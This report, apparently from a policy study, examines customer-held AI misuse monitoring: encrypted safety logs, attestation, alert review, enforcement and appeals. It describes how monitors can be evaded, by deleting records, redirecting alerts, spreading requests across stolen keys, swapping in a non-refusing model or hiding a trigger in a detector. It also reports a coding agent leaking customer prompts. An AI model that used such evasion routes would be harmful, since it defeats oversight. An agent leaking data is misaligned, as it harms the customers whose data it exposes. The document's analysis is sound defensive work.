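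Suppose an agent at the bank tries to send loan files to an outside address. The analyst on duty learns that a possible data transfer took place at 14:32 and gets a request identifier. If the bank's application saved that identifier with its own copy of the conversation, the analyst can find the loan files within minutes. Otherwise, the analyst knows when the possible transfer took place but can't tell what data was involved.

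The encrypted safety records may not fill the gap. Convective reports that OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record when a customer manages its own keys, which leaves open whether the customer's key alone can. Gogia warns that PSP is not a forensic record for the customer, and that ZDR moves the burden of investigation without removing it. A bank should therefore keep its own log of requests, with identifiers, whichever vendor it uses.

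OpenAI learns much less from an alert than the customer does, but a series of high-severity cyber alerts from a government agency could still count as "government usage context" under GSA's clause.

### "No employee can read it" and "no system can read it"

Both companies say that their staff cannot read the stored content, but their software can, because it has to decrypt text to search it.

Customer-managed keys don't change this. *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS*, Anthropic's guide to its general key service, describes how the customer creates an encryption key on AWS and then gives Anthropic access to it. This encryption protects the records from someone who steals the storage without the key, but not from the software that has permission to open them.

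A hosted model has to read the prompt, so the bank has already accepted some exposure. Under older ZDR arrangements, the credit memo is readable inside the vendor's systems for about as long as the model takes to write it. Under EFS, the vendor's software can reread the memo for as long as the memo stays in the window. If the software reread a 30-day window once a day, it would decrypt the memo about 30 times. It could instead read each conversation once and keep a running summary, but the summary would contain confidential client information, and the bank would need to know where it was stored.

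Anthropic also warns customers that their cloud provider may charge them for "data egress", meaning data moved out of their storage. This suggests that in at least some setups the analysis happens outside the customer's account. If each of the bank's 300,000 stored requests takes up 100 kilobytes, the whole store is 30 gigabytes, and rereading it daily would move about 900 gigabytes a month. OpenAI's statement that content "remains on infrastructure the customer controls" similarly describes where the content is stored, since OpenAI's automated systems still have to process it.

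An engineer or intruder who could change the analysis software might be able to make it reveal what it reads. The promise about employees therefore depends on controls over that software, and the customer cannot inspect those controls just by owning the storage.

Private Retention weakens the promise further. In August, OpenAI said that customers would control the encryption keys for content on its servers and that its staff would have no copy. Its current terms exclude this content from human review "unless required by applicable law". That exception may cover only suspected child abuse images, which OpenAI has to report. If it covers anything else, OpenAI must have some way to make the content readable to a person, and a bank should ask how it does this.

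The promise about employees is still valuable, because several of the strictest secrecy rules depend on who reads the information. If the bank stores the records itself, a court would also normally have to ask the bank for them, which gives the bank a chance to object.

EFS reduces the GDPR problem but doesn't eliminate it. The hospital decides where the records are stored and who may open them, but Anthropic still chooses what the software searches for and probably how long the hospital must keep the records.

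### Content that still ends up with the vendor

According to its documentation, Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years even with ZDR. Anthropic describes EFS as a form of ZDR, and the passage does not exempt it, so this exception could undo much of the benefit of EFS.

This is hard to reconcile with Pogorelec's report that Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer. Anthropic may have written the exception for its older arrangements and not updated it. A customer should get a written answer from Anthropic before telling its own clients that no AI vendor keeps their data.

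Some features also fall outside EFS, and Anthropic handles them inconsistently:

- **Overnight batches.** Anthropic's service refuses new batch jobs under EFS. A bank that submits a thousand loan files this way gets an error, which is inconvenient but safe.
- **Hosted agents.** Claude Managed Agents, which runs long tasks on Anthropic's servers, does not run under EFS.
- **Uploaded files and code execution.** Anthropic tells customers not to rely on the API to block these. The request may succeed, and Anthropic may then keep the file until someone deletes it or it expires.
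- **Web search.** Recent versions run code to filter the results, so they fall outside EFS unless the customer turns that filtering off.
- **Structured outputs.** This feature forces answers into a fixed data format. A customer that encrypts its records under its own key loses it for Covered Models.

The last restriction could affect the credit memo. If the bank's application uses structured outputs to copy Claude's figures into the loan system, the bank has to choose between using that feature and using its own encryption key.

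An organisation with a ZDR arrangement cannot use Anthropic's self-service HIPAA setup. Anthropic refers such customers to a separate guide on how its health agreement applies. A hospital should establish how the agreement applies to it before sending patient notes under EFS.

OpenAI's exceptions also depend on the service. Its real-time voice service is eligible for ZDR but not for Private Retention. If OpenAI withdrew ZDR from a hospital that used this service for a voice assistant on its wards, the hospital could not simply switch the assistant to Private Retention.

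### If the customer deletes a record or withdraws a key

OpenAI's customers must keep the safety records for 30 days, but they own the storage and can normally change its settings. A hospital's routine clean-up program could delete a week of records by accident. OpenAI's index would still list them, so its software could detect that they were missing. Neither company explained in its announcement what it does when records disappear.

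Deliberate deletion is more dangerous, because the person who misuses the model may also run the storage. The bank can reduce this risk by keeping the records in a separate cloud account controlled by people outside the team that uses the model, and by using a storage setting that blocks all deletion until a fixed date.

A separate account also protects against an outside attacker who has only a stolen API key, since the key gives access to the model but not to the bank's storage. But the ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An attacker with that much access could delete both the records and any Safety Cases waiting in the same storage. A log on the developer's servers would survive. OpenAI would at least still have the category and severity of any alert its software had already raised.

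If the customer withdraws its encryption key, the vendor's software can no longer read the stored records or compare activity across sessions. Real-time scanning can continue because it doesn't need the records. The vendor would probably still have to suspend access to the model, because otherwise any customer could turn off cross-session detection and keep using it.

Anthropic's API already rejects requests to Claude Fable 5 when an organisation's storage settings don't meet the retention requirement. If Anthropic treats a missing key in the same way, a hospital administrator who disabled the wrong key could cut doctors off from a tool they were using. The hospital should test what happens when a key is disabled before it relies on the model for clinical work, and keep another model available.

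A bank may also have a good reason to withdraw a key, for instance if it learns that an intruder has broken into the vendor's analysis software. It should disable the key rather than destroy it, because destroying it could leave the bank unable to read its own records, including any that a court had ordered it to preserve.

### Attackers who move between customers

EFS can compare activity across the accounts of one bank, where thousands of employees may use dozens of applications. But a bank's records and a hospital's are kept in separate storage under separate keys. Neither company has described a way to compare the content of different customers' records under these systems.

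The earlier calculation, in which one account in a million is malicious and each suspicious request triples the odds, shows how much this could weaken detection. Suppose a thief makes 15 suspicious requests, spread evenly over keys stolen from five companies. If software could link all 15 to one person, it would put the probability of malice at about 93%. With only one company's three requests, it would put the probability at about 0.003%. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties switched between stolen keys in a similar way.

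The developer could combine the requests only if it knew that they belonged together, which it can sometimes learn without reading any content. For example, one network address might use all five keys within an hour. OpenAI excludes account data, metadata and usage statistics from what it calls customer content, so it can still look for such links. It also receives alert categories from many customers, and might notice that five hospitals produced the same kind of alert in one week.

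It is less clear how much Anthropic can see. Under its older ZDR arrangements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which would let it compare scores between customers. Its EFS announcement said only that the flags go directly to the customer. Where AWS or Google operates the safeguards, Anthropic may see nothing. An attacker who used one key on Bedrock, one on Google Cloud and one on Anthropic's own API would leave traces with three companies.

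Developers can recover some of the loss by running the search where customers keep their records. If Anthropic discovers a new attack method in traffic it still stores, it can update the detection software to look for that method in each customer's records separately. Nobody has to pool the text, and the search can go back as far as the records do. This works once someone has recognised the pattern, but it doesn't help with a campaign that looks suspicious only when someone compares several customers' records.

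Anthropic's data processing terms limited how far it could combine customers' personal data even when it held the records itself, so customer-held storage is not the only obstacle to detection.

### No published detection rates

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published detection or false alarm rates for its system. Anthropic calls its safeguards "state-of-the-art" but gave no figures in its announcement. So the argument that customer-held monitoring catches nearly as much as monitoring a developer's own log is based on the systems' design.

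The case for running detection on customer-held records is fairly good for EFS when an attack stays within one customer, because the software can analyse the same text that it would have found in Anthropic's log. However, Anthropic's own investigators would lose the chance to read a flagged conversation. That could matter a great deal for rare threats such as the chikungunya request, since a bank's security team would be much less likely to see the significance of a question about viruses. For PSP, the case also depends on how often OpenAI samples.

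A bank can measure detection itself if the vendor agrees in advance. Its security testers could run harmless imitations of slow attacks over several weeks and count how many trigger an alert. A small test proves little, because a system that catches only three-quarters of these attacks would still catch all of them in a test of ten about 6% of the time. With 30 attacks, the chance of a perfect score falls to about 0.02%.

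False alarms are easier to count because the customer now receives every full alert and can check which ones were false. Under the 30-day log, only the developer had figures across many customers. The banks that negotiated EFS together could pool their counts and publish a false alarm rate without revealing any prompts.

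## How can a customer check that its data are not read or kept?

The table ranks, from weakest to strongest, five kinds of assurance customers can get about how a vendor handles their data. Only remote attestation, a signed statement from protected hardware about which software it is running, describes the machine that is about to receive the prompt.

| Assurance | What it proves | What the customer still has to trust |
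|---|---|---|
| Contractual promise | The vendor is liable if it breaks its word and someone finds out | The vendor's conduct and its defences against intruders |
| Outside auditor's report | The controls the auditor tested worked in the cases sampled | Everything outside the sample, and everything since |
| Access log shared with the customer | Who opened which records, by the routes the log covers | That no other route exists |
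| Customer-managed keys | Nobody can read the stored records without the key | What the vendor's software does with the text it decrypts |
| Remote attestation | Which software the protected machine is running | That the software has no serious flaws and the hardware is sound |

An auditor's report usually covers a period that has already ended. It can also miss violations. If a vendor's staff opened flagged conversations 2,000 times in a year, ten of those times without good reason, an auditor who examined 40 of the 2,000 at random would miss all ten about 82% of the time.

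A customer can test an access log by asking the vendor's support staff to open a harmless, marked conversation and checking that an entry appears. An entry shows that the log records access by support staff, but an engineer with direct access to the storage might still read conversations without being logged.

Customer-managed keys add a second log, because the customer's key service records each request to use the key. But cloud software often uses the customer's key to unlock another key, which it then holds for a while, so one entry can cover thousands of reads.

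### Two million prompts with bait inside

In 2026 the industrial security company Dragos tested whether AI services keep prompts private. HD Moore, its chief research officer, published the results on 19 November. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the team found three breached providers, stolen prompts and zero data retention (ZDR) settings that were ignored.

In *Dragos*, Cornelißen (2026) describes a test in which a team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. The prompts contained AWS keys, passwords and web addresses that existed nowhere else. Each secret went into only one request, so any later use of it would point to the route that had leaked it.

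Attackers had broken into at least three companies that run models for others, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the attackers in the largest breach took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October and tested some of the stolen keys within hours. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

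In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked ZDR, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the case. This doesn't prove that the providers had stored them, since an intruder can copy a prompt while the model is processing it. ZDR limits how many earlier requests an intruder can steal, but it doesn't protect requests processed during the break-in.

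Prompts were also read without any intruder. In a marketplace that gives each request to the cheapest seller, sellers could log and read prompts, and some tried the passwords they found. One Chinese AI lab's systems extracted web addresses from about two-thirds of the requests marked as zero data retention (ZDR) or as not to be used for data collection.

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, said its security monitoring had copied web addresses from some forwarded requests, including ZDR ones, into a security log and had automatically visited some of them. MiniMax has since switched this off on the routes it identified and deleted the addresses. The monitoring had kept part of what customers had asked MiniMax not to keep, and they learned of it only after outsiders had planted bait.

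Prompts can also leak from copies kept for reasons other than misuse monitoring. Together AI, which runs other developers' models, had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential that gave access to them, and someone downloaded the samples, including five planted decoys, according to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026).

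The study cannot show that any provider does not read or keep customer data. Bait detects a reader only if the reader uses it, so a company that quietly stored every prompt would have passed the test. A visit to a planted address may also come from an automatic scanner rather than a person. Dragos did not name the three breached companies, and its findings give no failure rate that a bank could apply to its own supplier.

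Many of the requests also passed through several companies. McDaniel (2026) writes in *Dragos Canary Study* that the team traced about 2,000 routes, that every company along a route could see the whole prompt, and that several hundred routes ran through a system nobody could identify. A ZDR mark on such a request is a much weaker commitment than a ZDR agreement with the company that runs the model. The study is therefore strong evidence against reaching models through chains of resellers, but weaker evidence about a hospital that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

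OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, removed three of them and withdrew zero data retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints, each an entry point to one provider's copy of a model. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that the company cut some endpoints as a precaution, so the count overstates the number of failures. OpenRouter is now adapting the method to run such tests continuously.

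A bank could do the same. If it added ten baited prompts a day, it would send 300 in a month. A thief who copied a random 1% of the bank's traffic over that month would have a 95% chance of taking at least one, though the bank would find out only if the thief tried to use the bait.

### A safety monitor in protected hardware

Confidential computing means processing data inside hardware designed to keep even the machine's operator from reading it. Combined with remote attestation, it could let a bank check a safety monitor before giving it any records. A full design would work like this:

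1. The developer publishes each version of the monitor, along with a fingerprint calculated from its code, in a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite.
2. When the machine starts, its hardware measures the software by calculating the same kind of fingerprint from what it has loaded.
3. The bank's key service sends the machine a random number. The chip signs a statement containing that number and the fingerprint, so nobody can reuse an old statement.
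4. The key service checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and looks for the fingerprint on the bank's approved list. If both are right, it releases the decryption key in a form that only that machine can open.
5. The monitor reads the records, but it can send out only a message in a fixed format, such as a category and a severity.
6. An updated monitor has a new fingerprint, so it gets no key until the bank approves it.

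The narrow output prevents a monitor that is faulty or built to leak data from putting a client's file in an alert. With four categories and four severity levels, each alert carries at most four bits of information. A monitor limited to 100 daily alerts could leak 400 bits a day, or roughly 50 characters of text, which is enough for a client's name but not for a credit memo. The limit also has to cover timing, since the exact time of each alert could carry more information.

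Small companies already offer the early steps. Sol pbc sells a journal app that sends heavy computing work to a protected machine in Microsoft's cloud. According to *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), the app checks AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh statement of what the machine booted, NVIDIA's evidence about the graphics chip, and the firmware version. If any check fails, the app sends nothing. The values it expects are built into its open-source code, so the company can't change them without visibly releasing a new version.

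Since 2024, Apple has run a much larger system, Private Cloud Compute, for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly logged software can read it, and Apple publishes those software versions for researchers to inspect. Apple's engineers cannot log in to the servers remotely and receive only logs in formats fixed in advance. But the servers are built to delete each request after answering it, and detecting misuse across sessions requires keeping some information from earlier sessions.

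OpenAI is working on that harder case. In a 2026 talk at a conference of the computing association USENIX, OpenAI's Sai Deep Tetali argued that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali also lists problems with these designs, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

If the developer can update the monitor without approval, a bank no longer knows what is reading its records, but if the bank takes a week to approve each new version, an attacker has a week to use a method the developer already knows how to catch. Appeals are also difficult because the developer's staff can't look at the flagged text. OpenAI's system lets the customer choose whether to share the relevant information, so a hospital contesting a mistaken block may have to disclose the conversation it was trying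 to protect.

Protecting only the monitor would achieve little if the model processed the same prompt on an ordinary server. OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). The service runs OpenAI's models inside protected hardware. OpenAI had not announced a price.

Protected computing slows AI models only modestly. Zhu and colleagues at Phala, a company that sells it, tested NVIDIA's H100 chips in 2024 and found that it slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%, and the largest models hardly at all. Most of the delay came from encrypting data on its way to and from the graphics chip. These figures come from a seller and an older chip, and the slowdown may differ for a monitor that rereads a month of records, but speed no longer seems a good reason to refuse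 protected computing.

### What attestation missed in November 2026

Attestation can detect a kind of tampering that has already happened. For two days in November, an intruder at the hosting company Prime Intellect replaced a DeepSeek model with a copy that almost never refused harmful requests. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that refusals on one set of 100 harmful prompts fell from 98 to 1, while scores on tests of general ability did not change. A customer judging the model by its ordinary answers would not have noticed the swap, but attestation that covered the model's weights would have revealed it to anyone who checked.

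In the same month, attackers took prompts from Phala, even though it runs models only in protected hardware. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the attackers came in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, and that the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Miller thinks proper use of the hardware should have stopped them.

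NEAR AI, another seller of protected computing, had its protection switched on when an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source software that served its models, and ran code inside the protected machine. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have watched requests being processed, including confidential ones. Attestation can confirm that the approved software started, but not that the software is free of such flaws.

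Publishing the code had not been enough either. Volunteer reviewers had noted in August that the software's control functions needed no password, but they missed the two further steps the attacker used. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software underlying both companies' systems. A bank that relies on attestation therefore needs someone competent to read the code, and should find out who has. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected chips, often with physical access, so customers still have to trust whoever guards the data centre.

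### When the detector has to stay secret

In the cases described so far, the customer could read the code. But AI developers have good reason not to publish their misuse detectors, since an attacker with a copy could privately test thousands of versions of a request until one passed. If the program is secret, a bank can use its fingerprint only to confirm that the program has not changed. The bank still cannot tell whether the program is looking for malware or for news of mergers.

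A developer could reduce the conflict by splitting the monitor in two. An open outer program would control the network connection, the storage and the format of alerts. The secret detector would run inside it, with no other way to send anything out. The bank could then verify that the detector can't copy a client's file to the developer, even without knowing what the detector looks for.

That would leave the detector's purpose hidden. A detector could report merger news under the label "cyber, severity 3", and the alert would look like any other. A European hospital also has to know what it is allowing a supplier to search for, which it can't learn from a sealed program.

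An independent inspector could fill much of this gap. The inspector would examine the secret detector under a confidentiality agreement and test whether it raised alerts on documents that show no sign of misuse, such as draft merger agreements and patient notes. If satisfied, the inspector would sign that version's fingerprint, and the bank's key service would release the key only to signed versions.

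AI developers already let outsiders examine some of their systems. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, names the outside groups Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as pilot assessors of OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. It includes rules for a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest and publication. This is a useful precedent, but the groups are assessing whether the safeguards work. A bank would also want someone to certify that each version of a detector looks only for what the developer says it does.

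A detector is harder to inspect than ordinary code because it is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell how it will behave by reading its weights. The inspector can mostly only test it, and the tests could miss a rare hidden trigger. Developers may also want to update detectors daily. It would be more realistic to inspect the outer program thoroughly and the detector by regular sampling, because the outer program limits the damage if the inspector misses a problem in the detector.

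### Sending less in the first place

Customers can also remove identifying details before a prompt leaves their systems. The bank's software could replace the client's name with "Company A", keep the list of replacements, and restore the real name in the credit memo that comes back. The vendor never receives the name, so the customer doesn't have to trust the vendor to protect it.

The software misses some identifying details. Dernoncourt and colleagues tested a neural network on US hospital records in 2017, and it found 97.4% of the identifying words. Suppose a hospital sends 700 notes a day with 20 such words in each. If the errors were independent, about 290 notes would still contain at least one. A tool that found 99.5% would leave at least one in about 67 notes.

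Other details can also identify a client after the name is removed. A shipbuilder's turnover and home port may be enough to reveal which company wants a loan. Removing those details would spoil the credit memo, so redaction works best for tasks that don't depend on them, such as checking a letter's grammar. Redaction usually does little harm to misuse detection, since malware looks the same without the client's name. However, if the software replaces a name differently in each session, the monitor may not detect that two requests concern the same target.

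Developers can also study summaries of many conversations instead of reading individual ones. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in 2024. A model identifies the topic of each conversation, and software groups similar conversations. Another model describes each group without personal details, and the system drops groups that are too small. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio reproduced the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the rules.

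Summaries of grouped conversations are suited to detecting bulk abuse, but a minimum group size removes the rare cases that worry developers most, such as the chikungunya request. Software still has to read every conversation to produce the summaries, so a hospital would have to verify that software too. The developer can add random noise to each count so that nobody can tell whether a particular patient's conversation is in it. Noise of about ten either way would hide one conversation without hiding a jump from 40 to 400.

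### Why not analyse the text while it stays encrypted?

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting them. In principle, a vendor could then scan a patient's note without its staff or software being able to read it.

Running a large model on encrypted data is still far too slow. Dong and colleagues reported in 2023 that a related method, which splits the data between several computers, took about five minutes to produce one token (roughly three-quarters of a word) with a model far smaller than today's best. At that speed, a 300-word credit memo would take about 33 hours. Methods have improved since, but no developer appears to sell its most capable models this way. Encrypting the text only for the monitor hides nothing from the company that runs the model if the model still needs the unencrypted prompt to answer it.

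The result of the calculation is also encrypted, normally under the customer's key, and faster computers won't change that. The developer would learn of an alert only if the customer decrypted it and reported it honestly, which is no help when the customer is the one misusing the model.

Encrypted computation is already practical for simple lookups. Apple uses it to let iPhones check an unknown caller's number against a database without revealing the number to the database's operator. A police force or hospital could check a file's hash against a developer's list of known malware in much the same way, without the developer learning which file was checked.

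## Who investigates an alert, and who else may be told?

An alert means only that software has found something suspicious. Someone still has to find out what happened, decide whether to restrict access, and work out who else may or must be told. Customer-held monitoring leaves most of this work to the customer, but the developer can still cut off access to the model.

### From alert to closed case

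When the bank's agent tries to send loan files to an outside address at 14:32, the analyst on duty begins with triage, deciding how urgent the alert is and what to protect first. OpenAI's software reviews an agent's actions but does not hold each one for approval, so the files may already have left. OpenAI tells customers to stop the rest of the task, preserve the identifiers and the record of what the agent did, and avoid retrying the task automatically.

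The analyst then compares the agent's actions with what the person who started it wanted. If a loan officer asked the agent to send the files to the bank's outside valuers, the alert was a false alarm. If nobody recognises the address, the cause could be a stolen key, a dishonest employee or an agent that misread its instructions. The bank would revoke the key, suspend the employee's access or reduce the agent's permissions, depending on the cause.

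If OpenAI stops an agent running through its API, the agent cannot resume, even after a false alarm. Users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex can sometimes read the findings and let the agent continue. But according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, customers with zero data retention (ZDR) get no detailed explanation and have to start again.

Before closing the case, the bank should record who decided what, restore any access it removed by mistake, and tell the developer whether the alert was right. A one-word reply would be enough. Without it, a developer that cannot read the text cannot learn which alerts were false, so it cannot correct the classifier that produced them.

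### Three possible reviewers

Anthropic says that human reviewers of flagged activity still add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, even as automated review improves. These reviewers could work for the developer, the customer or an independent firm.

| Reviewer | Expertise | Authority to see the content | Speed | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Know attacks on many customers, but not who does what at this one | Depends on the contract and the type of record | Fast, until they have to ask the customer something | Want to avoid a scandal and keep a large customer |
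| Customer's own staff | Know the people and the work, but may not recognise a rare threat | Usually have it, though not for every file | Minutes at a large bank, perhaps days at a small clinic | May be judging a colleague or their employer |
| Independent reviewer | Can cover both, if the firm employs the right specialists | Needs its own contract and clearances | Slow, unless already under contract | Smaller, though whoever pays has some influence |

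A customer's security staff are not automatically entitled to read everything either. Banks, for example, keep merger files away from most of their employees. The customer therefore needs a list of who may open each kind of record, with a deputy for each person, before the first alert arrives.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to offer independent review of individual alerts. A customer could hire a firm that investigates security breaches, but a hospital would need a health privacy agreement with the firm, and a bank would have to treat it as another supplier. That is too much work for every false alarm, so the customer's own staff should handle most alerts. An independent reviewer should handle any that implicate the staff's supervisors.

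### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Banks have long investigated dishonest employees. An alert about a lending officer has to reach someone the officer cannot influence. In OpenAI's API, a customer sets up alerts separately for each project, and anyone with permission to manage those settings could presumably redirect them. A bank that sets up alerts for 39 of its 40 projects will receive none about the last one. Someone who misuses the model and also runs the project could send the alerts to a mailbox that nobody reads. Another department should control the settings and regularly check that a test alert arrives.

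A slow compliance team can do as much damage as a dishonest one. Suppose a hospital receives 20 alerts a day and its only reviewer can close 10. After 30 days, 300 alerts are waiting. If the reviewer takes them in order, the next alert will wait another 30 days, and the stored conversation will then be due for deletion. Taking severe alerts first helps only if the severity labels are reliable. The ShinyHunters case showed that even one day is too long to wait on a suspected stolen key, so the hospital should disable the key at once and investigate afterwards.

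The hardest case is an organisation that approves the misuse. Suppose a bank's senior managers order its security team to break into the email of a journalist who is investigating the bank. The compliance team receives the alert, confirms that managers authorised the work, and closes the case as routine security testing. One customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement praised having control of "what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected", but here that control would let the bank conceal the alert.

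The developer could not spot such a bank from its record of dismissals, because if only about one alert in a thousand is real, an honest team would also dismiss nearly all of them. An independent reviewer could choose a sample of dismissed alerts without the bank's help and reopen them. Suppose the bank dismisses 500 alerts in a year, five of them wrongly. A reviewer who reopened 50 at random would have about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. Reopening every severe cyber alert would work better, if the journalist's case was labelled as one.

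### Acting on a category and a severity

OpenAI says it can use its limited signal to decide whether enforcement is necessary. It can ask the customer for an explanation and restrict one user or the whole organisation. It could also notice that one account has produced eight severe cyber alerts in a month and that the customer described all eight as security testing.

AWS sends its questions to the email address on the customer's account and may suspend access to Bedrock if it gets no reply. A bank could therefore lose the service if that address belongs to an engineer who has left. Microsoft similarly advised customers without human review to be ready to respond to notices of suspected abuse.

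A developer that sees only the label may block legitimate work or allow misuse to continue. "Cyber, severe" would fit a thief, the bank's own testers, the police examiner with the seized ransomware, and the managers spying on the journalist. The developer might cut off the testers or accept the managers' explanation. It might also punish the victim of a crime by suspending a bank whose key someone has stolen. Eight alerts are no stronger evidence than one if they all come from the same misunderstanding.

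The bank can supply evidence without handing over the prompts. For example, it could show the developer a signed authorisation for the security test that lists the dates and the systems covered. This would clear the real testers, and the managers would have to forge a document to pass the same check. A developer should be willing to impose a short restriction based on the label alone, but it should ask for evidence before it ends a contract.

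### OpenAI's restrictions for suspected cyber misuse

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out rules for API models that the company rates High or Critical for cyber risk, including GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI may temporarily revoke access if suspicious activity passes "defined thresholds". It publishes no numbers for these thresholds, which makes it harder for attackers to stay just below them but also prevents a bank's testers from knowing how close they are. OpenAI says it is still calibrating the system and may occasionally flag legitimate security work.

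If a customer attaches a safety identifier, a code that stands for one person, to each request, OpenAI may restrict only that person's access, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may restrict the whole organisation's access. The code can be a scrambled form of an email address, so OpenAI can block one employee without learning the employee's name.

ZDR customers face the same restrictions, and OpenAI may also block a single request that a classifier flags as suspicious. The resulting error can arrive partway through an answer, so a hospital's application must not present a partial list of drug interactions as complete. Reviewers have no stored conversation to read for ZDR customers, and OpenAI does not explain what they examine instead before they restrict a customer's user.

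OpenAI's documentation describes two seven-day periods, one during a restriction and one before access is cut off. OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they want cyber access back "before the 7-day period ends", which implies that the restriction normally lasts a week. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, written for GPT-5 and currently applied to biology and chemistry, OpenAI responds to repeated high-risk requests with an error and a warning email, then cuts off the organisation's access if the requests continue past a period that is usually seven days.

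Individuals can fare worse than organisations. If OpenAI is highly confident that someone has broken the biology or chemistry rules, it blocks that person's identifier completely, and it says it currently has no way to unblock one. A toxicologist wrongly flagged by the classifier could therefore lose access indefinitely. The hospital could issue a new identifier, but OpenAI asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The hospital can find out quickly, because OpenAI's *Webhooks* lists automatic notices for warnings and deactivations.

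### Appeals

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says that, for enforcement in general, the company may notify the customer of its reasons, may reassess the decision if the customer appeals, and will reverse it if the appeal succeeds. The page gives no deadline, and says OpenAI may act against people who file manifestly unfounded complaints. In May 2026 the page directed customers to appeal by email or through the support team, but later wording from OpenAI directs them to an appeals form.

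Some customers complain in public forums that appeals fail. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a company writes that OpenAI closed its account and rejected its appeal. It suspects someone misused a leaked key. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a cybersecurity recruiter describes losing an account after pasting in candidates' résumés. The recruiter received what looked like a form reply and doubts that a person read the appeal. Nobody has verified either story, and both writers had reasons to leave out unfavourable facts. But a label without context would mislead in cases like a leaked key or a résumé full of hacking terms.

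### Cutting off a bank or a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft 400 discharge summaries a day, and the developer suspends the whole organisation for a week because of one clinician's questions. If each summary takes a doctor ten minutes longer to write by hand, the hospital loses about 467 hours of doctors' time, and some patients wait longer for a bed. Something similar may already have happened on a smaller scale. In *Unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, which is also an unverified account, a customer of Microsoft's OpenAI service complains that Microsoft blocked its whole service when it should have refused a single request. The customer had medical students who might have uploaded explicit medical terms.

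An AI agent that stops suddenly can leave work unfinished. If a bank's agent stops after updating 600 of 1,000 loan records, staff have to find the 400 that are still out of date before anyone relies on them.

DORA already requires EU banks to have exit plans for suppliers that support critical or important functions, and HIPAA requires hospitals to plan for emergencies that damage systems holding patient information. As a backup, a hospital needs another supplier or a way to work without a model, because suspending its developer account could also stop a second application on that account.

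The developer can limit the harm by restricting as little as possible. Disabling one stolen key stops the thief and leaves the bank's other applications running. Suspending a whole hospital's access makes sense only if the developer cannot tell which user or key is dangerous and waiting could do more harm than the suspension. Safety identifiers and separate keys for each application make that situation much rarer.

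### Who must be told, and who may be?

US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. The provider must also preserve the content for a year. Neither the customer's contract nor HIPAA can prevent this. AWS warns that customers may have duties of their own. Doctors, for example, generally have to report suspected child abuse under state law, whatever the developer does.

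A mistaken report can do lasting damage. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google flagged the images and reported him, and it refused to restore his account even after the police cleared him. A hospital that sends clinical photographs of children to a model should know how to reach the developer's reviewers quickly, because a report is hard to take back.

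**Emergencies.** The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops companies that offer communication or computing services to the public from disclosing what their customers send. A company may, but does not have to, give the content to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. An attack on a hospital's ventilators would probably qualify, but a plan to steal from a bank's customers online would not.

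The emergency exception does not let the company send the content to a private victim, but the Act lets it give private parties other records, such as the time of an attack and the network address it came from. Courts have not settled how the Act applies to AI models, and some of its protection for stored data may not apply if the developer is entitled to read prompts for its own purposes. The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter because it requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though it is debatable whether an AI model counts as a hosting service.

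In September 2025, TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* reported that OpenAI's reviewers could refer conversations to the police if they found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had banned the shooter's account months earlier without telling the police, and promised to change how it makes referrals. A developer that sees only an alert's category and severity could not judge whether a threat was serious and imminent, so the customer's reviewer would have to recognise the threat and call the police.

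HIPAA lets a hospital give patient information to the police in limited cases, such as under a court order, to report a crime on its premises, or to help find a suspect. If there is a serious and imminent threat, the hospital may also tell someone who can prevent it what they need to know to do so. The toxicologist treating the man from the disused depot could therefore tell the police that an open container of nerve agent was still there. The police would need the location and the symptoms, but probably not the man's medical history.

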